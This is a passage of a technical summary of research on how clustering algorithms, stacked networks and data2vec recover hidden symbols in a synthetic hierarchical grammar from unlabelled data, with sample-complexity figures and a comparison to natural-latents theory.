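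Those networks learned from class labels. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* studies learning without them, starting with an algorithm that resembles recursive grouping. For each group of symbols, the algorithm estimates the probabilities of a symbol in a nearby group. Synonyms give the same probabilities, so it clusters them, replaces each group with a symbol for its cluster, and repeats one level up. Under conditions that keep the clusters distinguishable, it recovers all the hidden symbols below the root from about v · b³ samples, where v is the number of symbols per level. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number does not depend on depth.

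The paper then tested whether neural networks follow the same rule. For each method, it measured how the required number of samples grew with b. The theory predicts that this number grows as b³.

| Method | Levels | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering algorithm | 5 | 3.1 |
| Stacked network that predicts and clusters | 4 | 2.9 |
| data2vec | 4 | 2.8 |

The third method, data2vec, is an existing technique that trains a network to predict its own internal representation of masked parts of the input. The network was not explicitly trained to form clusters, but its representations of synonyms moved closer together at all three hidden levels below the root. For networks trained to predict the masked symbols, the number of samples needed followed the earlier formula, v · b^(L+1). With 16 symbols, ten expansions each and four levels, that formula gives 1.6 million samples and the other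 gives 16,000, ignoring constants.

These results are evidence that different learning methods can converge on the same hidden variables, but they also show that convergence depends on the method and the amount of data. A network trained on masked symbols learns the lower levels first, so with limited data it would share only those levels with a network trained by data2vec. The data are also unusually clean. The tree is fixed and there are no ambiguous expansions, so the model has no counterpart to ambiguous words such as *program*.

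The learned variables are not natural latents in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, although their paper does not discuss this model. Given a hidden symbol, the group below it is independent of the rest of the string, so the symbol satisfies mediation between the two. It fails redundancy because the group determines the symbol exactly, but the rest of the string usually leaves several possibilities. Networks can therefore converge on variables that the translation theorem does not cover. Redundancy may guarantee agreement, but the networks in these experiments agreed because of the task, the training method and the structure of the data.

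However, no amount of unlabelled data could reveal the class at the root, which is the broadest category in the hierarchy. All top-level groups are equally likely, and the strings do not show which of them belong to the same class. Data2vec's representations let a small additional network predict the class, but only after training on labelled examples.
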